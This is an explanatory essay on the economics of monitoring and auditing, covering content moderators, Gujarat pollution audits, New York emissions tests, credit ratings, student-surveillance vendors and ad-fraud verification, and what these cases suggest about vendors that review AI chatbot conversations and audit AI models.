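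Reviewers working through a queue could also pick out the easy cases if the system let them. Facebook's system made this harder because its software served posts in no particular order and the auditors sampled decisions at random.

Changing a definition can change a score even when people write the same things. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to consider a recent breakup when judging hostility toward a gender. Newton reports that "I hate all men" still broke the rules unless the writer had just broken up with a boyfriend. The change would have reduced the number of violations that moderators recorded, though Facebook may have had a sensible reason for it, and nothing suggests that it was trying to improve its figures.

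The categories in the EU reports have a similar effect. Trujillo and colleagues found that most platforms classified none of the posts they removed on their own initiative as illegal. Several treated illegal posts as breaches of their own terms instead. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked when a post that broke its terms was also illegal, and it did so for 28.9 percent of its removals under its terms. A reader who looked only at the figures for illegal content would conclude that most of these companies had found none on their own.

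A score can also change because the way it is measured has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, and that nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributes this largely to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. The previous figures were probably too low, so better labeling made Meta's results look worse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company has begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, which may also shift its next figures.

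The choice of denominator can make the same errors seem serious or trivial. Meta reported that about one in ten of the posts it removed in the third quarter of 2025 was removed by mistake, and that these mistakes amounted to fewer than one in every 1,000 posts produced. Users produced hundreds of billions of posts in those three months, so even the second rate could mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Meta published both rates together, but a vendor could advertise only the smaller one.

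Some figures have no denominator. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of it, Meta may have got better at finding it, or Meta may have removed more innocent posts. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so mistakes probably increased. But as with Anthropic's bans, the appeals can't show what share of the 66.6 million actions were wrong.

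Working faster produces more decisions at a lower cost each, but it can make those decisions worse, as Valera Zaicev said of the higher daily target in Dublin.

Guessing the auditor's verdict is harder to detect, because it looks the same as knowing the rules. Phoenix moderators had the public guidelines, a longer internal version and 15,000 words of further commentary. When news broke, they also tried to agree among themselves on whether a graphic image should come down. Sometimes they settled on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk around the floor correcting them. Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying quality reviewers to change a verdict, but two former quality reviewers told Newton that it happened regularly.

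### Paying for what can be measured

This can happen even when everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, paying for those parts can make the work as a whole worse.

One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work is on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. The builder divides his attention between care, t₁, and speed, t₂. What the work costs him in effort depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so attention to one comes at the expense of the other. The owner pays him a wage of

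w = αx + β

where x is an imperfect measure of speed, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. Two assumptions do much of the work in the model. The builder will put in a reasonable amount of effort for the fixed sum alone, perhaps because he likes his trade. And the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder takes no care at all.

If the bonus rate is above zero, the builder earns money for speed but not for care, so he puts everything into speed and the result is worthless. If the rate is below zero, he neglects speed. If it is exactly zero, he gains nothing by favoring either, so he is willing to divide his effort as the owner asks. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even though the owner could measure speed and even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

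Moderators and reviewers of AI conversations are measured on decisions per day and agreement with the auditor. Their unmeasured work includes reading the rest of a long conversation, noticing a kind of harm that no rule covers, and telling the client that a rule makes no sense. The model predicts that stronger rewards for the measured work will draw effort away from the unmeasured work, much as the moderators in Phoenix and Dublin described.

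Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some may also cheat. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

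Some evidence from business supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. The same logic would lead a developer to do the least measurable monitoring itself. OpenAI's small team for conversations about harming others fits that pattern, though privacy would be reason enough to have one.

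The result applies better to a reviewer's pay than to a vendor's contract. A reviewer on a fixed salary may read carefully out of pride or concern for the people in the conversations. The vendor has to pay wages for each hour of careful reading, so a fixed fee with no checks would tempt it to do as little as possible. In the general version of the model, a bonus also becomes more attractive when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. This may be true of reviewing, since someone who knows the rules thoroughly might decide simple cases faster and also be better at recognizing an unusual one.

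As another solution, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong bonuses, and tasks that are hard to measure into another, with weaker bonuses. A monitoring vendor could give one group of reviewers a daily target for spam and have another group read long, ambiguous conversations on a fixed salary. The Phoenix site did not separate the work this way, and Miguel's queue mixed racist jokes with videos of murders.

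## What happens when the company being watched chooses and pays the monitor?

A vendor hired by the company it monitors can lose business by reporting failures accurately, because the client can replace it with a firm that finds fewer. Researchers found evidence that pollution auditors in India and car inspectors in New York passed polluters and cars that should have failed. In India, false reports became much rarer after polluters could no longer choose or pay their auditors and other engineers began repeating some of the measurements.

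### What a milder report is worth

To shade a report is to make it milder than the evidence supports, for example by leaving out a finding or calling a serious fault a minor one. For a vendor that cares only about money, shading pays when

d × V > q × L

where V is the value of the contract, d is how much shading raises the chance that the client renews it, q is the chance that somebody catches the vendor, and L is what the vendor then loses.

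Suppose, for illustration, that a contract is worth $2 million and a milder report raises the chance of renewal from 60 to 90 percent, so d is 0.3. Shading the report is then worth $600,000 on average. If getting caught would cost the vendor $10 million, shading is profitable whenever q, the chance of getting caught, is below 6 percent.

The example assumes that the client prefers good news, which is often untrue. A bank that wants to stop its chatbot from promising refunds needs to hear about every failure and has good reason to drop a vendor that hides them. In that case d is negative and shading is never profitable. The client is more likely to want a mild report when an outsider such as a regulator or a court will read it, or when a bad report would delay a launch. A manager whose product is waiting for approval may also prefer a clean result, even if the company as a whole would be better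 off with the truth.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If the chance of getting caught were 1 percent, L would have to exceed $60 million for honesty to be more profitable in this example, and many start-ups have much less than that to lose. For a small vendor, raising the chance of detection may therefore deter dishonesty more than raising the penalty.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

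Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's emissions and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

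Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

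| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something a monitor has already judged. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

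The new system changed both sides of the inequality. A plant could no longer dismiss its auditor or withhold the fee, so a mild report added little to the auditor's income, and d fell toward zero. Back-checks raised q, and the bonus meant auditors had more to lose if their reports were inaccurate. The higher fee also covered the cost of doing the work.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney smoke. They reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered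 the auditors' readings rather than bunching them just below the limit.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in 20. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

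Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and limiting the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came from the worst polluters and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

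Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to get them punished. An accurate report on a chatbot might likewise change little if nobody who reads it can or will act.

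The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus made a difference by itself. Auditors working under the old system also seem to have become more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects could fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

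A developer that hires a firm to judge its model picks and pays its own monitor, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. Very large online platforms also pay for their own audits in the EU.

Back-checks would be easier for AI conversations in one respect, because a stored conversation doesn't change from day to day as smoke does, so a second reviewer can judge exactly what the first one saw. Agreeing on the right answer is harder. Gujarat had a legal limit in milligrams, while the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed on about a quarter of them. The colleges also had the regulator's backing when they visited factories, whereas an outsider checking a vendor's verdicts usually needs the client's permission to read the conversations.

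### Car inspections in New York

Competition normally gives customers more of what they want, and car owners in New York State wanted to pass their emissions test. The state licensed private garages to do the testing and fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so the garages couldn't compete on price.

A garage had much more to gain from repairs than from the test. Maintaining a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010.

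Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase means roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect. The researchers estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 additional passes over the four years.

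The researchers did not observe cheating directly, so they looked for signs that it explained the extra passes. One sign was that nearby rivals raised the pass rate of cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults recorded by a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several self-checks that the car completes only after some driving. The older cars could pass with two incomplete self-checks and the newer ones with only one, so the trick worked better on the older cars.

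New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few regular customers, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. Competition had little effect on luxury cars' results, and the owners of these cars were less likely to switch garages. Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect, because garages choose where to open and busy areas may differ in other ways.

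AI monitoring has some of the same features. Several young companies compete for clients, and some may not survive without the next contract. But they can compete on price and speed as well as leniency, and many of their clients want to find faults, whereas a car owner gains nothing from failing a test. The client most like the car owner is one that buys a safety test mainly to satisfy someone else, such as a large customer who wants evidence that a chatbot is safe.

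### Credit ratings and the choice of what to publish

Credit rating agencies, such as Moody's, grade the risk that a borrower will not repay a debt. The issuer, which sells the debt to investors, usually pays for the rating. In 2007 and 2008, many mortgage investments with the highest possible rating collapsed. An analyst at one agency had written in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

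*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) presents a mathematical model of the credit rating business. An agency sets its fee, studies an investment and receives a signal that the investment is good or bad. The signal is right with probability e. The agency then offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An issuer will not pay for a bad rating, so an agency that receives a bad signal must lie or lose the fee.

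If it lies, it gets caught only when the investment defaults. A bad investment does so with probability p, and the agency then loses R, the future profits that depend on its reputation. It therefore inflates the rating when

fee > e × p × R

This inequality has the same form as the one for monitoring vendors. The chance of getting caught, q, is e × p, where e is the chance that the agency's signal is right and p is the chance that a bad investment defaults. The value of d is 1, because a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If e is 90 percent and p is 20 percent, q is 18 percent, so the agency lies whenever the fee exceeds 18 percent of what its reputation is worth.

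The model assumes that after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues admit that this is difficult in practice. Telling whether a monitor of AI conversations lied would be harder still. An honest monitor with 80 percent recall misses one violation in five, so one missed harmful conversation doesn't show that a monitor was hiding anything.

In the model, the agency is also more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, because the issuer can then charge those investors more and the agency can ask for a higher fee. The same is true when a client is large or returns often, because the agency has more business to lose. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that American regulators examined, 12 firms arranged 80 percent of the business. Dependence on large clients may also matter for AI, where a few developers run the most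 widely used models.

When there are two rating agencies, an issuer can see both ratings and buy only the better one, a practice called ratings shopping. Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one, even though a second agency could give investors more information. This is a weak argument for giving one AI monitoring vendor a monopoly, because the model holds the agencies' accuracy fixed, whereas rival vendors might build better detectors to win clients.

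Shopping for ratings can mislead people even when every agency is honest. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings had become inflated only recently, which Skreta and Veldkamp attributed in 2009 to investments becoming more complex. Honest ratings of a simple investment should be close together, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. For a complex investment, honest ratings can differ widely, and the highest, which the issuer would prefer, is probably too high.

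The same thing could happen with safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model deserves a score of 80 on a test, and three honest vendors each estimate that score with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the three estimates will average about 84. With a typical error of 1 point, it would average less than 81. A developer that published only the highest score would mislead its readers even though every vendor reported honestly.

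Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outside assessors confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Several of these researchers work for organizations that test AI models, so they would probably benefit from a larger market for audits. Their paper mainly covers assessments of companies and their models, whereas a vendor that filters live traffic may never produce a public report.

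### Having other clients to lose

A vendor with many clients may be more honest because it has more to lose. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo made this argument about auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor caught helping one client hide bad news may lose its other clients, so an auditor with more clients risks more income by cheating.

Suppose a vendor has N clients, each worth V, and would lose all of them if caught. L is then N × V, and the inequality becomes

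q < d ÷ N

With d at 0.3 and five clients, shading is profitable when the chance of getting caught is below 6 percent, as in the first example. With 50 clients, it is profitable only below 0.6 percent. The threshold is higher for a vendor that depends heavily on one client, as TaskUs did when it earned a third of its revenue from Facebook. Losing all its revenue would cost such a vendor only three times what the big client pays, so the threshold is 10 percent.

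Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But under the old system, plants chose their auditors, so an auditor could also profit from a reputation for leniency. A reputation for accuracy helps a vendor only if the people who choose it, or who rely on its reports, value accuracy and can recognize it. Unlike an ordinary chatbot user, a deployer could recognize accuracy by testing its filter with known violations.

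A vendor's employees may also have less to lose from a scandal than the vendor does. An account manager who reports bad news could lose her largest client this year, while the damage from a later scandal would fall on the whole firm, perhaps after she has left. Even a firm with a lot to lose may not be honest. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it collapsed after the Enron scandal.

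### Outside vendor or in-house team

Denis Shilov of White Circle argues that even an outside vendor with a conflict of interest may be a better judge than the developer. A vendor that reports a serious fault might lose one contract, while the developer might have to delay or withdraw a product worth far more. The vendor's staff can also keep working for other clients, while the developer's employees rely on their employer for their whole salary.

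However, some of White Circle's investors work at the developers. Nolan reports that they include Romain Huet, who runs developer relations at OpenAI, and Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic. Founders of the AI companies Mistral and Hugging Face have also invested. Some of the people who would gain from White Circle's success therefore also have an interest in the developers' models looking good. They may simply want such a product to exist, and their investment doesn't mean that any of them influences what the software flags.

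Some of the New York garages tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These internal garages did not become more lenient when there were rivals nearby. Bennett and colleagues estimate that among garages with no rivals nearby, the internal ones had a pass rate about 4 percentage points lower than the public ones, after adjusting for model, age and mileage. Their vehicles may have been used harder in ways the data don't capture, but the result is still a reason to doubt that an outside inspector is always stricter than an internal one.

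A police department has no customer to please and needs its cars to work, but a developer may gain a lot by releasing a model sooner. The developer's own team is therefore probably least reliable when judging faults that would delay a release. This makes Shilov's argument strongest for judgments of the model itself, as long as the developer isn't the client.

### Bias that nobody intends

Money can also influence a monitor without anyone deliberately slanting a report. Don Moore and colleagues called this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). An auditor who depends on a client gradually comes to see things from the client's side. She gives the client the benefit of the doubt on one close question, which makes it easier to do so on the next, and she never thinks she is being dishonest.

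The inequality doesn't describe this kind of bias well because it assumes that the vendor weighs the gain against the risk. Someone who believes her judgment is fair sees no risk, so a heavier penalty may not change what she does.

The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for hope, because the same firms reported more truthfully when the rules changed. But many of the false reports seem to have contained invented numbers, which are hard to produce by accident. Random assignment also weakened the ties between auditors and plants, so it could have reduced unconscious bias as well as deliberate cheating.

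Reviewing AI conversations leaves more room for unconscious bias than reading a pollution meter. A reviewer may have to decide, for example, whether an answer to a distressed user was clumsy or dangerous. The reviewer can favor the client in many such close cases and still have a defensible reason for each decision.

An agreement score may not reveal a reviewer's bias toward the client. Suppose a vendor reviews 1,000 answers, of which 800 are easy to judge and 200 are borderline. An impartial reviewer would call half of the borderline answers violations, but the vendor's reviewer, who leans toward the client, calls only 40 percent of them violations. An impartial second reviewer then judges the same answers. If the two reviewers agree on every easy answer and judge the borderline ones independently, they will agree on about 900 answers. Two impartial reviewers would also agree on about 900,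 so the agreement score is about 90 percent either way.

If both reviewers were impartial, each would be the more lenient one in about 50 of the 100 disagreements. Here, the vendor's reviewer is the more lenient one in about 60, and chance alone would produce a count that high or higher only about 3 percent of the time. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat used a measure that could detect this kind of bias, because it recorded whether an auditor's readings were above or below the back-checks, not just how far apart they were. A client could compare its vendor's verdicts with a second reviewer's in the same way, provided that the second reviewer doesn't also work for the vendor.

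## Does it help if someone else pays?

A client that pays a company to monitor someone else usually wants to hear bad news, so the company has little reason to hide it. The results can still be poor. Schools pay firms such as Gaggle to monitor their pupils, and officials in one Kansas district dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts. Advertisers pay firms such as DoubleVerify to check whether people or bots see their ads, but the platforms that trade the ads control some of the data and decide whether to act on a warning.

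### Schools that watch their pupils

Gaggle scans what pupils search for and write on school laptops, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. Its software flags possible signs of bullying, self-harm or violence and sends a screenshot to the firm's reviewers. If they think the matter may be serious, they alert the school, by phone when the danger looks imminent. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

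About 1,500 American school districts with some six million pupils use Gaggle, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle's competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed.

The school district of Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay Gaggle, a school monitoring vendor, $328,036 for three years, or about $5 per pupil per year. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils, a tenth of the district, including about one in four pupils at one arts school. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about consent, a silly chat between friends and a short story with a mildly violent scene. The monitored files also included role-play with AI chatbots, so Gaggle already monitors some AI conversations for a client that neither built nor deployed the chatbot.

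The reporters learned this partly by accident. They had asked the district what kinds of writing set off alerts, and officials sent them links to Gaggle's screenshots without realizing that no password protected them. The links opened almost 3,500 documents with students' names still on them, on subjects including depression, eating disorders and heartbreak. In at least six, students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender.

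The district apologized. Gaggle now requires a login to open a screenshot after 72 hours. The company told the reporters that the links have to work without one until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly from their phones at night. A vendor that flags more also stores more private writing that can leak this way.

The error figures from Lawrence, Kansas, are more precise because the Associated Press obtained the district's assessments of the alerts through a records request. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye (2025) reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health." Schools elsewhere rarely publish such figures,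 and the vendors don't disclose their false alarm rates.

A precision of about one-third is not bad for a monitor that looks for something rare, and is well above the 19 percent in the earlier example of a million chatbot conversations. Lawrence officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But these figures do not show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

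### What happens after an alert

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the school does next. In Lawrence, the principal's office called in pupils from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as containing nudity. The system had already deleted the pictures from their accounts, and only pupils who had kept copies could show that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings.

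After friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee typed an offensive joke about killing Mexicans into a school chat. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A 2023 state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment."

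True alarms can have serious consequences too. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of the cases ended with a pupil in the hospital for an involuntary mental health examination. Some of those pupils may have been in great danger. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

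Staff also describe benefits. A Vancouver counselor said families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert prompts the school to call. In another Washington district, a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking knew a staff member was reading the alerts and used them to ask for help. Lightspeed told Lurye its software helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive."

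Researchers can't yet say whether the benefits outweigh the harm. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2023), a review for the research organization RAND, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Nobody had thoroughly studied how these programs affect suicide prevention. Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't help a school that has too few counselors.

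### Why the vendor flags too much

Demand for this kind of monitoring often begins with a tragedy. GoGuardian's early products kept pupils away from pornography. Then a pupil died by suicide at a school that was testing the software, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented it. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that GoGuardian responded with a system that searched for signs of self-harm. At first it matched keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts.

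A vendor in this market knows what a client will ask after a death. Suppose one of its reviewers thinks there is a chance p that a message shows real danger. Let F be what a false alarm costs the vendor and M what a missed danger costs it. A vendor that cares only about money alerts the school when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the vendor $5 in goodwill and a missed danger costs it $500,000 in canceled contracts. The vendor then alerts the school to anything with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real danger.

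The best threshold for everyone together depends on all the harm, whoever bears it. If a false alarm does $500 of harm to pupils and staff in time and distress, and a missed danger does $5 million of harm, the vendor should send an alert when the chance of real danger is above about 1 in 10,000. That is still a very low threshold, because failing to help a suicidal child is much worse than an awkward meeting. But the vendor's own threshold is ten times lower, because it bears 10 percent of the harm from misses and only 1 percent of the harm from false alarms.

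So a high share of false alarms does not by itself prove that a vendor flags too much. The problem comes from the gap between the two percentages, and either one can be the larger. A shooting makes the news, but nobody may ever learn about a bullied pupil whom the software overlooked. A vendor that loses nothing from such a miss has little reason to look hard for that kind of harm.

Some vendors also present large numbers of detections as a success. Business Insider reported that one company said it had detected 5,000 self-harm or suicide situations among pupils in a week. A school can't tell from this figure how many of the pupils were in danger.

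False alarms do cost the vendor something. Gaggle pays people to screen the software's flags before a school sees them, presumably because schools mind false alarms. Clients can also leave. Schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, and most staff found it helpful. But the school board voted to stop using it in 2023, after an advocate reported that an alert had revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family.

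But many schools share the vendor's bias, because people blame them for misses too. Patterson told Bryan and Lurye that if a pupil makes a threat on a school device, "the school's going to be held liable." One counselor in Vancouver welcomed even minor alerts, because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know. The harm from a false alarm falls mostly on the pupil, who is not the client and often can't opt out.

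Pupils and parents have begun to sue, but the Tennessee family and a group of pupils in Lawrence both sued their school systems rather than the vendors. The Lawrence pupils argued in 2025 that Gaggle's surveillance was unconstitutional. If the plaintiffs win, the schools will have more reason to care about false alarms. This will affect the vendors only if the schools pass on the cost or cancel their contracts.

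Heavy monitoring can also reduce recall. The Vancouver counselor said that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. A girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Some pupils who need help probably do the same, so the vendor has less text from which to identify them.

### Advertisers that pay to find bots

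Advertisers want accurate monitoring because they don't want to pay for ads nobody sees. When a web page loads, a selling platform auctions ad space on it and buying platforms bid on behalf of advertisers, all in a fraction of a second. The visitor may be a bot, a program that opens pages automatically. DoubleVerify and its competitor Integral Ad Science (IAS) help advertisers avoid bots before the auction, which the trade calls "pre-bid" filtering. They also check afterward which ads went to bots, so advertisers don't have to pay for them.

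DoubleVerify earned $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only $18.9 million of this came from the platforms and publishers that sell ads. Advertisers paid the other 91 percent, mostly as a fixed fee per thousand ads measured, which DoubleVerify earns whether the ads reach people or bots. The firm has more than 2,500 customers, and none provides more than a tenth of its revenue, so it doesn't depend on pleasing any one of them.

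In March 2025, a small company called Adalytics published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, which suggested that these services often failed. Adalytics obtained the records of three bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages. Every visit in the records came from a bot, so Adalytics could count misses without guessing which visitors were human.

The bots had received ads from thousands of brands since at least 2020. Some were US Navy ads with code that referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. One of the bots identified itself as a bot and had been on the industry's standard list of bots since 2013. An IAS tool for publishers still labeled this kind of bot as human 17 percent of the time, and the figure was 77 percent for bots that did not identify themselves. Adalytics cautioned readers not to assume that a particular vendor was at fault when a bot received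 an ad.

### The verifiers' answer

DoubleVerify (2025) called the report inaccurate. It said that more than 90 percent of the examples involved URLScan, a security tool that does not identify itself as a bot and is therefore much harder to catch. It also said that the code in the ads belonged to a buying platform, and that in at least one case the advertiser had not turned the filter on.

DoubleVerify reviewed all 115 examples in which Adalytics said bots had received ads. In 62 of them, it found no sign that it had been measuring the ad. Another ten involved ads too old for its records. In the remaining 43, it said, it had correctly identified the bot after the ad ran and removed the ad from the count that the advertiser pays for. DoubleVerify therefore reported no misses among those 43, but they are fewer than half of the examples, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

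The Media Rating Council, an industry body that accredits firms measuring ads and audiences, took much the same view. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that its rules require firms to remove bots from the count afterward, but not to block them beforehand. Blocking a bot immediately can teach its operator how the detection works. But the council had not tested each of Adalytics' examples, and had not audited IAS's pre-bid service or the IAS tool that mislabeled the bots.

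The main factual dispute is whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. Adalytics wrote that some advertisers' records and invoices suggested they had. DoubleVerify says its process removes such ads from the bill. The Media Rating Council's audits can't settle the matter because they don't cover billing. Even a refund may not fully compensate an advertiser. An agency chief told AdExchanger in *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* that a refund doesn't cover the other costs of the campaign.

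### What the platforms control

Before an ad runs, DoubleVerify can warn a buying platform about a bot, but it can't stop the platform from bidding. According to the Media Rating Council, DoubleVerify compiles lists of suspicious internet addresses, browser descriptions and device numbers, and the platform chooses whether to check a visitor against all three, some or none. Accreditation covers the quality of the lists but not what the platform does with them.

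PPC Land reported that some of the largest buying platforms did not pass a visitor's browser, device type and internet address to the verifiers' pre-bid services. Executives at several agencies, publishers and brands had believed that the verifiers could use this information. DoubleVerify acknowledged that some platforms may not support pre-bid avoidance of simple bots. It said that on one large platform that can't look up browser descriptions, it still avoided more than 99 percent of these bots by using other signals.

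The platforms may not be solely to blame. A former IAS employee told AdExchanger that verifiers could collect the browser description themselves, and a bot specialist called the misses "a detection failure." Another explanation was that IAS examined only a sample of its traffic. A former employee claimed to have seen its bot detection running on only half of that traffic, but the Media Rating Council said that none of the bot detection services it audits uses sampling.

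Limited access puts a ceiling on what any monitor can find. If v is the share of violations that the monitor is able to examine, and r is its recall on those, then

overall recall = v × r

A monitor that catches 90 percent of the violations it can examine, but can examine only half of all violations, catches 45 percent overall. It can truthfully advertise the 90 percent, and a client that doesn't know what share of violations the monitor can examine cannot correct the figure.

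A verifier that gets most of its money from advertisers still has reason not to upset the platforms, because it depends on them for access. DoubleVerify warns investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that platforms have "significant control" over how it provides its services on them. Some platforms offer competing services at much lower prices or for free. The platforms are also DoubleVerify's customers, because they buy ads themselves, and the company says a strained relationship with them could hurt its revenue.

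### The critic's own interests

Adalytics has its own reason to find fault with DoubleVerify, because it sells a competing service. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over the report in May 2025. Adalytics called the suit an attempt to silence criticism, as MediaPost reported in *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

On April 27, 2026, Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, let most of the case go ahead, including the false advertising and defamation claims. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, but DoubleVerify may try to revive it. At this stage the judge had to treat DoubleVerify's allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the report was accurate. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify must show that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With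 Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

The judge also had doubts about DoubleVerify's case. DoubleVerify argued that some of the ads might have come from customers who don't use its pre-bid service, but it did not allege that any significant number of its customers go without that service (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*).

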